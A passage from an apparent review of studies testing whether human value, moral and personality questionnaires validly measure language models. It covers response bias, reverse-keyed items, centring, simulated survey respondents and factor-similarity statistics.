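The six-trait model fitted the British answers only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.07. Fitting it to GPT-3.5's answers gave correlations above 1 between factors, an error that has also occurred with human answers to the short Moral Foundations Questionnaire in several countries. The software found no solution for GPT-4's answers.

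Peereboom and colleagues then looked for whatever factors the answers did contain. The human answers had seven factors, most of which matched the six traits. GPT-4 also had seven and GPT-3.5 had five, but few of them made sense. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. Many such items describe bad behaviour, such as being willing to steal a million dollars if one could never get caught, so this factor may reflect how strongly the model disagreed with unflattering statements in a given run. Two of GPT-4's smaller factors each contained items from only one trait. The researchers repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures, with 401 answers per model at each, and again found no sensible structure.

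GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at being denied something one feels entitled to, which might have alarmed a safety researcher who saw only the subscale scores. But in the same runs, its scores on all four dark traits correlated positively with honesty-humility, at about 0.41, whereas the human correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were about −0.23. They have the same sign as the human ones, which could be taken as evidence of validity, but they may be a side effect of the varying temperature. If a model normally scores high on honesty and low on cruelty, its more random answers at higher temperatures move both scores toward the middle of the scale, which makes them negatively correlated.

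Like the comparison of moral questionnaires and vignettes by Nunes and colleagues, this study uses runs of one model as its respondents, so there is little reason to expect human factors even if the model has stable traits. Peereboom and colleagues concede that factor analysis would be inappropriate if a model resembles one individual, but add that the correlations between honesty and the dark traits should then still match the theory. However, the theory concerns differences between people, and one person's random fluctuations need not follow it. Sühr and colleagues avoid this objection by using personas, so the missing blocks in their study are stronger evidence than the missing factors here.

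### Twenty-five models as respondents

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, treated each model as a respondent and wrote new items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Because repeated answers from one model are not independent, he weighted them so that each model counted as one respondent.

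Contreras kept five factors, with alphas from 0.93 to 0.97. Two halves of the data gave almost identical loadings, but a strict confirmatory model had a CFI of only 0.53. He regards such a fit as typical of broad personality factors and relies on the stability of the loadings instead. The CFI is also hard to interpret with 25 respondents and 100 retained items. Still, his result shows that high alphas with a poor fit also occur in newer language models, and with items not borrowed from human psychology.

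### Simulated men, simulated women and real people

Simulated respondents have done better with shorter scales. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers could try out new questionnaires on a language model before paying human participants. In each of four studies, GPT-4o-mini answered as about 300 people, each described only by age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity. They averaged its answers over three wordings of the prompt and compared them with those of about 300 British people.

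The first two studies used existing scales, one on noticing signs of climate change and one on confidence in one's computer skills. The other two, on shame and guilt about using AI and on anxiety about AI, selected items by a factor analysis of the simulated answers and then gave those items to people.

| Scale (items) | Real vs simulated: configural CFI | Metric CFI | Scalar CFI | Simulated men vs women: configural CFI | Scalar CFI |
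|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate awareness (15) | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 | 0.827 | 0.640 |
| Computer skills (25) | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| AI shame and guilt (9) | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| AI anxiety (13) | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.972 | 0.967 |

Cipriani and colleagues accepted at least configural and metric invariance between simulated men and women in every study, with reservations about the climate scale. This doesn't show whether the scale works the same way in models and people, because one model produced both groups of answers from prompts that differed only in a few words. If the model's answers to an item don't reflect what the item means, this will usually be true for both groups. An item could have a loading of 0.25 among both simulated men and simulated women but 0.60 among real people. It would pass the invariance test between the simulated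 groups and still be a poor measure of the trait.

Cipriani and colleagues also tested the scale on AI shame and guilt for a fourth level, residual invariance, which additionally requires the noise variance of every item to be equal across groups. The scale passed when they compared simulated men with simulated women, with a CFI of 0.996. But when they compared the simulated answers with those of real people, the CFI was 0.000 and the software returned an inadmissible solution.

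The left half of the table compares simulated with real answers. On the two new scales, simulated and real answers reached scalar invariance, although the CFI for shame and guilt dropped by 0.011 at the last step, slightly more than the cut-off allows. This is the best evidence so far that one factor model can describe both people and a language model. But the researchers had kept the items whose simulated answers already formed clean factors, which gave the model the advantage that people have on ordinary questionnaires. The PVQ-RR and the MFQ are more like the two older scales, because psychologists chose their items based on people's answers. Of those older scales, the climate scale failed at the configural level, and the computer scale only came close to metric invariance.

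The simulated individuals were also inaccurate even though the factors matched. In the computer study, each simulated person had the age and gender of a real participant. The simulated scores for communicating online correlated at 0.30 with the real participants' communication scores and slightly more strongly, at 0.35, with their problem-solving scores. The simulation probably captured how age and gender relate to general computer confidence, but not what each person is good at. Cipriani and colleagues recommend using simulated answers for early drafts of a scale, not as a substitute for validation on people.

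### The missing test for value questionnaires

A limited search of preprints in late 2026 found no study that ran a multi-group factor analysis of the PVQ or the MFQ on people and language models together. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes the evidence on whether simulated survey answers preserve human factor structures and correlations as "thin".

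Such a test would need each respondent's answer to every item, from both people and models, with the same wording and response options. The PVQ-RR is a better candidate than the MFQ because its factor model has fit the data from most human populations when researchers modeled each region of the circle of values separately. For the MFQ, the five-factor model would first have to fit the human answers. The Norwegian sample that Andersen and Dichas used would be large enough, but its Care and Fairness scores are too closely related for a clear test.

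Fitting the human factor model to answers from personas with the same demographic details as the human participants would show whether the questionnaire works the same way in simulated and real people. Rozen and colleagues collected 300 answer sheets per prompt, which is about the right number for this test, but the sheets from prompts with value anchors are unsuitable because those prompts supply much of the structure being tested.

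Testing whether the questionnaire works the same way across models requires each respondent to be a different model, preferably from a different family. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, lists a study that gave an older 57-item Schwartz questionnaire to 30 models from ten developers. Thirty models are too few to fit all 57 items at once. Fitting a single region of the PVQ-RR requires fewer models, and self-enhancement, with nine items, requires the fewest, but it is also the region where the factor model fits people worst.

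The design should also include several human populations. The PVQ-RR failed the test of equal intercepts even across human cultural groups, so a similar failure between a language model and Americans would not distinguish the model from another human group. A fit far better than any human group's would also be suspicious. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares simulated answers with human ones, counts correlations between items as errors whether they are stronger or weaker than the human ones.

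## Fifty-six models and the effect of reverse-keyed items

The PVQ-RR and the MFQ-30 have only forward-keyed items, so their scores can't show how much of the difference between models comes from a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Measuring that tendency requires questionnaires that also have reverse-keyed items. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality and risk-taking questionnaires, several of which have both kinds of item. They treated each model as one respondent and compared the answers with those of thousands of people. They did not test a value questionnaire, but their results are relevant to what a high alpha on one could mean.

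### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues assume that respondent $i$ answers item $j$ as follows:

$$R_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the response scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait $\theta_i$ is, for example, how outgoing the respondent is, in points on the same scale. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, so a strong trait raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones. The response bias $b_i$ is the number of points the respondent adds to every answer, and it can be negative. The last term is noise.

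Suppose a model has a trait of 4 and a bias of 0.5. Its forward-keyed answers average 4.5. Its reverse-keyed answers average 2.5, because the trait alone would give 2. Given the two averages $\bar{R}_f$ and $\bar{R}_r$, one can recover both quantities:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

This gives 3 + ½ × 2 = 4 for the trait and ½ × 7 − 3 = 0.5 for the bias, which is half the "agree bias" that Sühr and colleagues calculated. Without the reverse-keyed items, a researcher would have only the average of 4.5, which fits a trait of 4.5 with no bias as well as a trait of 3 with a bias of 1.5.

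The same two averages also show what respondents differ in. A higher bias raises both averages, while a higher trait raises one and lowers the other. If trait and bias are independent across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. With many items the noise nearly averages out, and each average has variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. The correlation between them is then

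$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

The value of $\rho$ ranges from −1, when respondents differ only in the trait, to +1, when they differ only in bias. It is positive when bias varies more than the trait. Rearranging the equation gives $(1+\rho)/2$ as the share of the variance between respondents that comes from bias.

### Differences between models and between people

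The personality inventory was the IPIP-NEO-300, which has 60 items for each of the Big Five traits, 40% to 60% of them reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who had filled it in earlier. They also used 24 instruments from a battery on risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks such as choosing between two gambles. In a choice task, the equivalent of reverse-keying is to vary whether the risky option is labelled A or B, so a model that always picks A would look adventurous on some problems and cautious on others.

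Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, which the researchers queried in April and May 2026. In the main condition, each model answered every item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero and could output only one of the allowed answers. The table shows the results for the five personality traits.

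| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages | −0.69 to −0.82 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Share of variance between respondents due to bias | 9% to 16% | 81% to 90% |

People who agree more with statements describing an outgoing person agree less with statements describing a withdrawn one, but models that agree more with one set also tend to agree more with the other. *GYROval* cites this reversal as direct evidence on whether the validity of human questionnaires carries over to models.

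The 81% to 90% is bias's share of the variance between models, so it depends on how much the models differ in the trait as well as on how biased they are. Suppose that among people the trait has a variance of 1 and the bias a variance of 0.15, so the bias share is 13%. If models had the same bias variance but a trait variance of only 0.03, their bias share would be 83%, although they would be no more biased than people. Such range restriction is plausible because developers train chat models toward a similar helpful manner. The finding therefore means that bias accounts for most of the differences between models, but not necessarily for most of each model's answers.

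Meyer and colleagues also estimated the size of the bias directly, by averaging its absolute value over the 14 instruments with reverse-keyed items. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across the models and was 0.09 for the human sample. They calculated the human figure from the whole sample's average answers, in which upward and downward biases cancel out, so a typical person's bias is probably larger than 0.09. It is therefore unclear how much more biased a typical model is than a typical person.

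Average bias was smaller in the proprietary models (0.23) than in the open-weight ones (0.48). More capable models were generally less biased, but leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still had noticeably different profiles depending on whether the researchers scored only the forward-keyed or only the reverse-keyed items. Ten proprietary models are too few for standard significance tests.

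### Why bias raises alpha

Before calculating alpha, researchers recode the reverse-keyed answers so that a high number always means more of the trait. Recoding also flips the sign of the bias in those answers. Two items keyed in the same direction then have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and two items keyed in opposite directions have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. In a long instrument in which a proportion $p$ of the items are reverse-keyed, the average inter-item correlation is approximately

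$$\bar r \approx \frac{\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Bias counts fully toward the correlation, as the trait does, when all the items are forward-keyed, but it cancels out when half are reverse-keyed. The table shows how much of the all-forward correlation should remain when some are reverse-keyed, if bias makes up 85% of the variance between respondents, as it roughly does for the models, or 12%, as it roughly does for people.

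| Share of reverse-keyed items | Models (85% bias) | People (12% bias) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 20% | 46% | 92% |
| 30% | 29% | 90% |
| 50% | 15% | 88% |

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' inter-item correlations averaged 0.61, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the correlations fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average inter-item correlation at −0.95 for the models (95% CI −0.98 to −0.90) and −0.41 for people (95% CI −0.68 to −0.05). People's answers were less consistent than the models' on the mostly or entirely forward-keyed instruments and much more consistent on the balanced ones.

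Some alphas on balanced instruments were negative, as low as −0.52 on one of the choice tasks. This also follows from the response model. In a balanced instrument with ten items, 25 pairs are keyed in opposite directions and 20 in the same direction. If the respondents differ only in bias, the negative covariances outnumber the positive ones.

Human answers also become slightly less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items grows. Psychologists usually attribute this to people misreading the reverse-keyed items or to the items measuring something slightly different. Meyer and colleagues suggest that response bias also contributes, in which case alphas are somewhat inflated even for people when a questionnaire has only forward-keyed items.

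### How far the result holds

Subject matter could explain part of the −0.95 correlation, because all the instruments without reverse-keyed items come from the risk battery, while the five personality traits are all nearly balanced. But when Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten conditions, some of which used only the risk instruments, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. It therefore does not depend on the contrast between personality and risk.

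The ten conditions varied whether the model saw the preceding items, whether it wrote an answer or the researchers read off its probabilities for the possible answers, and whether the response options appeared in the usual or the reversed order. In some conditions, the researchers inserted the answers of the 1,507 human participants into the conversation, so the model answered each item after seeing a real person's answers to the earlier ones. These checks cover only the open-weight models, because the proprietary models ran only in the main condition.

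The correlation between keying and consistency was also nearly the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters, differing by at most 0.09 in any condition. More capable models could still be less biased, because the correlation measures how closely consistency follows the keying, not how large the bias is.

The problem does not seem to come mainly from language models misreading negations, which are common in reverse-keyed items. When Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation, the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages changed by no more than 0.08. A 30-item impulsivity scale with only one explicit negation showed the same problem.

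Yes-saying doesn't explain the bias either, because some models lean toward the low end of the scale. Each model's bias was stable in direction and size, so it isn't random noise. It was most stable within one inventory and less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks, so a researcher can't safely estimate a model's bias on a personality inventory and subtract it from the model's value scores.

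The response model assumes that trait and bias are independent, that the bias adds the same amount to every answer, and that all items are equally easy to agree with. It has no term for a preference for extreme or middle options. Meyer and colleagues also mention that they tested only models in their default state, after assistant training. They also counted different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents. This is defensible because each size is trained separately, but models from one family may share a bias, so 56 models probably provide less evidence than 56 unrelated respondents would.

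### What the keys of the value questionnaires allow

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the result is untested beyond personality and risk, so applying it to value questionnaires is an extrapolation. It is still worrying, because neither the scoring grid of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* nor the averaging of PVQ-RR answers recodes any item.

Two details could wrongly suggest that the PVQ has reverse-keyed items. First, some items contain a negative word, such as the conformity item Schwartz quotes, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Agreeing with it raises the conformity score, so it is forward-keyed. Second, GESIS, a German social science institute, advises inverting answers to the 21-item version in the European Social Survey. The survey's original coding gives the lowest number to the strongest similarity, and inverting all 21 items corrects this. The items are still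 all keyed the same way because they change direction together.

If all items are forward-keyed, a high alpha can come from bias alone. Suppose a group of models has no values at all, but the models differ in bias enough for any two items to correlate at 0.61, the average that Meyer and colleagues found on forward-keyed instruments. For a subscale of $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

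This gives an alpha of 1.83/2.22 = 0.82 for a three-item PVQ-RR value and 3.66/4.05 = 0.90 for a six-item MFQ-30 foundation. Human alphas average 0.70 on the PVQ-RR and range from 0.64 to 0.86 on the MFQ, so models without any values would look more reliable than people.

This calculation attributes the whole correlation to bias, which probably overstates the problem. If bias accounts for 85% of the correlation, as on the personality inventory, the correlation due to bias is 0.52 and the alphas are 0.76 and 0.87, which would still exceed or roughly match the human alphas. The bias might be smaller on value questionnaires than on risk scales. Across the 56 models, bias averaged 0.30 on the personality inventory and 0.51 on the risk instruments, and Meyer and colleagues suspect that the training data contain more about personality tests than about risk scales. The PVQ and the MFQ are also widely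 discussed online.

Researchers can check for this bias even without reverse-keyed items. If bias alone drives the answers, an item about care correlates as strongly with an item about purity as with another item about care. The correlation between two subscales of equal length then equals their alpha, which is 0.82 for the PVQ-RR values and 0.90 for the MFQ foundations. Among the 1,282 Norwegians who answered the MFQ-30, no two foundations correlated above 0.67. A researcher who reports a high alpha for a set of models should therefore also report the correlations between subscales. A separate factor analysis of each subscale would miss the problem, because a uniform bias behaves like a single factor with equal loadings, so a one-factor model fits well every time.

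The MFQ-30's two attention items could also expose a strong bias. Nearly everyone should give a low answer to the item about being good at math and a high answer to "It is better to do good than to do bad". A model with a large upward bias would fail the math item, and one with a large downward bias would fail the other. A model with an upward bias of half a point would pass both, but its total for each foundation would be three points too high, since each foundation has six items.

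How much bias affects alpha also depends on who the respondents are. If they are personas or repeated runs of one model and the model's bias is the same in every run, the bias raises or lowers all the averages but leaves the covariances unchanged, so it can't inflate alpha. Bias can inflate alpha when the respondents are different models, as in the alphas that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues calculated by pooling four chatbots. In samples of personas, bias affects alpha only if it varies with the persona, for example if the model answers more enthusiastically as a cheerful character.

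### What centring removes and what it costs

Researchers who use the Schwartz questionnaires already have a remedy for uniform bias, because they usually centre the scores. Write respondent $i$'s score on value $v$ as the importance of the value $\tau_{iv}$ plus bias and noise, and let a bar mean the average over all values:

$$x_{iv} = \tau_{iv} + b_i + \varepsilon_{iv}, \qquad x_{iv} - \bar x_i = (\tau_{iv} - \bar\tau_i) + (\varepsilon_{iv} - \bar\varepsilon_i)$$

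Centring removes a uniform bias because the bias appears in both the score and the respondent's average. The bias also leaves the order of the values within each model unchanged, so it does not affect studies that only compare value rankings, even without centring.

Centring works less well when answers reach the end of the scale. Suppose a model without bias would rate universalism 5, security 4 and power 2. A bias of +2 would turn these ratings into 7, 6 and 4, but the scale ends at 6, so the model gives 6, 6 and 4, and universalism and security are tied. This matters for the PVQ-RR because people, and probably models trained on their writing, already use the upper part of the scale more. Centring also does not remove a preference for extreme answers, because that preference stretches the distances between scores instead of shifting them all.

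The subtraction also removes $\bar\tau_i$, the respondent's average concern for all the values. Psychologists disagree about whether this is a loss. Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, points out that centring fits the definition of values as a set ordered by relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that some people may be more guided by values in general, in which case their high ratings reflect more than a habit of answering.

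The component that centring removes is large in human data. In five samples that Borg and Bardi analysed, 76% to 100% of the correlations among the ten basic values were positive before centring, although some of these values conflict according to the theory. The first principal component accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance. Respondents' scores on it correlated at 0.98 or higher with their average rating, so centring removes almost exactly this component. Borg and Bardi found that the value circle looked rounder and fitted the data better after centring.

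They also describe a case where response style hid a real structure. Among people with little formal education, raw answers to a personality inventory did not show the Big Five factors, but the factors appeared clearly once researchers corrected for each person's average answer. A biased group of models could likewise have coherent priorities that only centred scores would show. However, a model's average rating is harder to interpret than a person's. It could reflect a general concern for values or only bias, and the PVQ-RR has no reverse-keyed items to tell them apart.

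Centring also creates correlations of its own. If $k$ centred scores each have variance $s^2$ and their average covariance is $c$, the variance of their sum is $ks^2 + k(k-1)c$. Centred scores always add up to zero, so this variance is zero, and

$$\frac{c}{s^2} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

*Factor-Analysis of Ipsative Measures* (1994) derives the same result for any set of measures that add up to a constant. The average correlation is −0.06 for the 19 values of the PVQ-RR, too small to matter much, and −0.25 for the five foundations of the MFQ. Any four foundation scores also determine the fifth, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Standard factor analysis requires one, so researchers can't simply fit the usual factor model to all the centred scores together.

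The Norwegian answers to the MFQ-30 show how much this changes a short list of subscales. If the five foundations have equal variances, one can calculate the centred correlations directly from the raw ones:

| Pair of foundations | Raw correlation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Care and Fairness | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Loyalty and Authority | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Loyalty and Purity | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Care and Authority | 0.18 | −0.60 |
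| Fairness and Authority | 0.08 | −0.63 |

Norwegians who care more about suffering also care slightly more about authority in the raw scores, but the two look like opposites once the scores are centred. Comparing centred model scores with raw human scores would be very misleading, and even if both are centred, a conflict between Care and Authority may be largely a result of the centring.

To avoid subtracting anything, Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the response scale for half of the items, so that a high number means strong agreement for some and strong disagreement for others. Nobody has yet tested this. A preference for high numbers would then raise half of the answers and lower the other half after recoding. Reversing the scale for all items doesn't achieve this, because the bias still pushes every item in the same direction. Andersen and Dichas came close when they administered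 the MFQ-30 with both numberings and averaged the results. A bias toward high digits cancels in that average, but a bias toward agreement does not, because the model would tend to choose the agreeing option under either numbering.

Writing new reverse-keyed items would address both kinds of bias, but it is awkward for the PVQ-RR because its response scale is lopsided. Schwartz and Cieciuch list 3 as "a little like me" and 4 as "moderately like me". If a respondent says that a person who considers wealth unimportant is a little like her, recoding turns her 3 into a 4, as if she had said that a person who values wealth is moderately like her. Reversing the numbering of the labels avoids this problem because each label keeps its meaning.

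## Simulated survey populations and their correlations

Simulating a population with a single model largely avoids the response bias that distorts comparisons between models. Researchers who want cheap survey data therefore give one model hundreds of persona prompts. They usually check the results by comparing, for each question, how many simulated and real people chose each answer.

Comparing the share of simulated and real people who give each answer does not test reliability or factor structure, which depend on how answers to different questions correlate. Suppose half of a population supports lower taxes and half supports stricter policing. A simulation can match both figures whether the same people hold both views or no one does.

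### Ten groups in the World Values Survey

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared the two kinds of match on the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes. They used Phi-3-mini, a small language model, to simulate ten groups: men, women, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. They simulated each group with a persona prompt and with OpinionGPT, a version of the same model fine-tuned separately for each group on posts from Reddit forums, such as one where Germans answer questions. The model answered 193 questions 500 times for each group, in independent draws at a temperature of 0.9.

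On individual questions, fine-tuning came closer to the real answers than persona prompts did for all but two groups. Persona prompts also made the answers too uniform, often because the model gave a single stereotypical answer nearly every time. The fine-tuned model often exaggerated disagreement within a group.

The model answered every question separately, so there were no simulated individuals whose answers could be correlated. Williams and colleagues instead calculated each group's average answer to the 175 questions with ordered options and correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. This gave 15,225 correlations for the real groups and the same number for the simulated ones. They compared the two lists using the correlation between them, which measures whether the same pairs of questions are related in both, and the root mean square error (RMSE), which measures how far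 apart the individual correlations are.

They also calculated a floor and a ceiling. For the floor, they shuffled the groups' averages separately for each question, which keeps each question's set of averages but destroys the links between questions. For the ceiling, they randomly split the real respondents into two halves and compared them. They repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 topics.

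| Compared with the real groups | Questions: correlation | Questions: RMSE | Topics: correlation | Topics: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled real answers (floor) | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Split halves (ceiling) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Fine-tuning was the better method on individual questions, but it was worse at reproducing which questions go together, and for topics it did no better than shuffled answers. Both methods were far closer to the floor than to the ceiling.

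The near-perfect ceiling shows only that the group averages are precise, because each half contains thousands of people from the same ten groups. It doesn't show that ten groups are enough to establish how values go together. The correlations are also unusually strong. Correlations between shuffled averages of ten groups have a variance of 1/9, so a floor RMSE of 0.85 implies that the real correlations have a typical size of about √(0.85² − 1/9), or 0.78. Individual people's answers to different attitude questions rarely correlate that strongly. The averages probably differ mainly between the four regional groups, so the test mostly measures whether the model knows which attitudes distinguish, for example, Germans from people in the Middle East. It doesn't measure differences between individuals, which are what factor models of the PVQ-RR describe.

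Other researchers have used a measure called self-correlation distance, which compares the correlations between a model's answers to different questions with the correlations between people's answers. Using the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries, they also found that good average agreement with people doesn't guarantee similar correlations. Their results changed significantly with the prompting method and with whether the model sampled its answers or always chose the most likely one.

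### How far personas move the value questionnaires

Questionnaire items can correlate across a simulated population only if its members answer differently. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, measured how much answers to the MFQ-30 and the PVQ-RR vary between personas. They gave both questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, under 200 persona prompts. Each persona combined eleven attributes, such as age, religion, occupation and country, drawn at random. The models answered both questionnaires on a six-point scale from "not at all like me" to "very much like me", although the original MFQ asks about relevance and agreement.

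On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option. Lee and colleagues summarise this concentration with an inertia index:

$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 6}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers over the six options. The index is 0 when the answers are spread evenly over all six options, 0.61 when they are split evenly between two, and 1 when all personas give the same answer. The table shows its average over the seven models for the MFQ-30. The third column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers with and without a persona, where 0 means that personas changed nothing.

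| Foundation | Inertia index | Change due to personas | Answers on the top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Care | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have built-in preferences for avoiding harm and for fairness, which personas barely change. All seven models showed the same split between Care and Fairness and the other three foundations. But the study has no human answers to compare with, and people also agree more about Care and Fairness than about the other three, so some of this stability across personas may be realistic.

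Their check on whether the personas cause the pattern is also weak. They drew three sets of 200 personas and found that each model's average answers correlated at about 0.99 across the sets. But all three sets came from the same list of attributes, so averages over 200 personas would agree closely even if personas had a large effect.

In three models, a persona's religion had a large effect on the Tradition score, which ranged from 2.48 for personas without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox ones. Religion had only a small effect on Universalism, and sex had almost no effect on any value. Naming a religion in the prompt thus works like a milder value anchor. It moves all the Tradition items together, which raises their alpha.

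### Thirty-seven models and 263 employees

Testing whether such correlations resemble human ones requires simulated and real people's answers to the same items. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) uses the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about their work performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change in their organisation. The items form 12 subscales in four questionnaires. None of the questionnaires measures values, but a value questionnaire would need the same analysis.

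Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė described 100 of these employees to 37 models, using profile fields such as age, education, managerial role, sector and how much their organisation had recently changed. The profiles included none of the employees' own answers. For each employee, the model answered all 68 items in one response, in Lithuanian.

Cronbach's alpha was higher for the simulated employees than for the real ones in 79% of model-subscale combinations, by a median of 0.05. Human alphas on these subscales are already around 0.8, so a small increase in alpha corresponds to a larger increase in the correlations between items.

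The items also correlated too strongly across subscales. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), a common measure of this, is the average correlation between items of two different subscales divided by the average correlation within them. If items correlate at 0.5 within each subscale and at 0.45 between the two, the ratio is 0.9, and the subscales are nearly indistinguishable. Researchers usually want it below 0.85. In the human data, 4 of the 12 pairs of subscales exceeded that limit, compared with about two thirds in the models' data. Only one of the 37 models matched the human figure. A general factor behind all the items of a questionnaire also explained 8 to 12 percentage points more of their common variance in the models' data than in the human data.

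Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model turns the profile into a single impression, such as "hardworking", and answers every item to match it, and that it may also reuse an answer from earlier in the same response. Response bias is a less likely explanation, because on the two questionnaires with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, answers to the two kinds correlated negatively, as they should, for all 31 models they checked. By contrast, Meyer and colleagues found positive correlations when each respondent was a different model.

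Correlations that are too strong can produce false findings. Among the real employees, attitudes to change were related to performance partly through engagement, with an indirect effect of 0.16. The median model gave 0.42. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven chains of three scales in which people showed no significant indirect effect, and the models' pooled answers showed a significant effect in four of the seven. A regression predicting performance from attitudes and engagement explained 28% of the variance in new human answers when they fitted it to other people's answers, but predicted worse on average than guessing the mean when they fitted it to simulated answers.

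The baseline without a language model was a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers with the same distribution for each item and the same correlations between items as a real sample, here the 163 employees whom the models had not simulated. On an overall similarity score from 0 to 1, the copula reached 0.82, the best language model 0.81 and the real answers of the 100 employees 0.89. The copula needed real answers to the questionnaire and the language models did not, so a near tie is a reasonable result when no data exist yet, but less impressive for a questionnaire that people have already answered.

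### When similar factors are no evidence

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also extracted three factors per questionnaire from the simulated answers, matched them to the factors in the human answers, and compared the loadings using Tucker's phi, which Schwartz and Cieciuch used to compare maps of values between cultural groups. By convention, a phi of 0.85 counts as fair similarity. Many models reached values near or above this, but so did loadings with shuffled item labels.

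The reason lies in the formula. Phi compares the two sets of loadings without first subtracting their averages. If two unrelated sets of loadings have the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\phi \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

Loadings that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 give a phi of 0.80 by chance. The audit also searched for the best match between factors, which raises this chance value further.

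Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels 500 times for each model and questionnaire. They counted the factor structure as preserved only if the phi with the real labels exceeded at least about 95% of the phis with shuffled labels.

| Questionnaire | Average phi | Average phi after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
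| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 35 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 35 |

The denominators exclude models whose answers gave no usable factor solution, including seven on the work performance questionnaire. Work engagement has the highest phi in the table, but ten models scored within the range expected by chance on it, including one with a phi of 0.856. The best-scoring model overall was also no better than chance on engagement with change.

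The chance level for work engagement may be high because all the questionnaire's items describe the same positive attitude and load in the same direction, while the work performance questionnaire includes a subscale on counterproductive behaviour. This is more likely than Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's explanation, which is that the engagement questionnaire has 17 items and three factors. The performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors, but its chance level is half as high.

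This problem hardly affects the phi values for the Schwartz circle, which compare positions on a map centred on zero. There $m$ is zero, and only rotating the map can raise phi by chance, to roughly 0.3 for 19 values. The problem would affect a comparison of loadings within one region of the circle or one MFQ foundation, where all the items are supposed to load in the same direction.

### Models that return probabilities instead of answers

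In a second audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used the same 100 employees to test 47 generative models and 14 "decision models". A decision model is a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point of the rating scale, separately for each item, instead of writing text. They also changed the scoring by recoding answers to reverse-keyed items before the comparison, which altered the order of the models but not the main conclusion.

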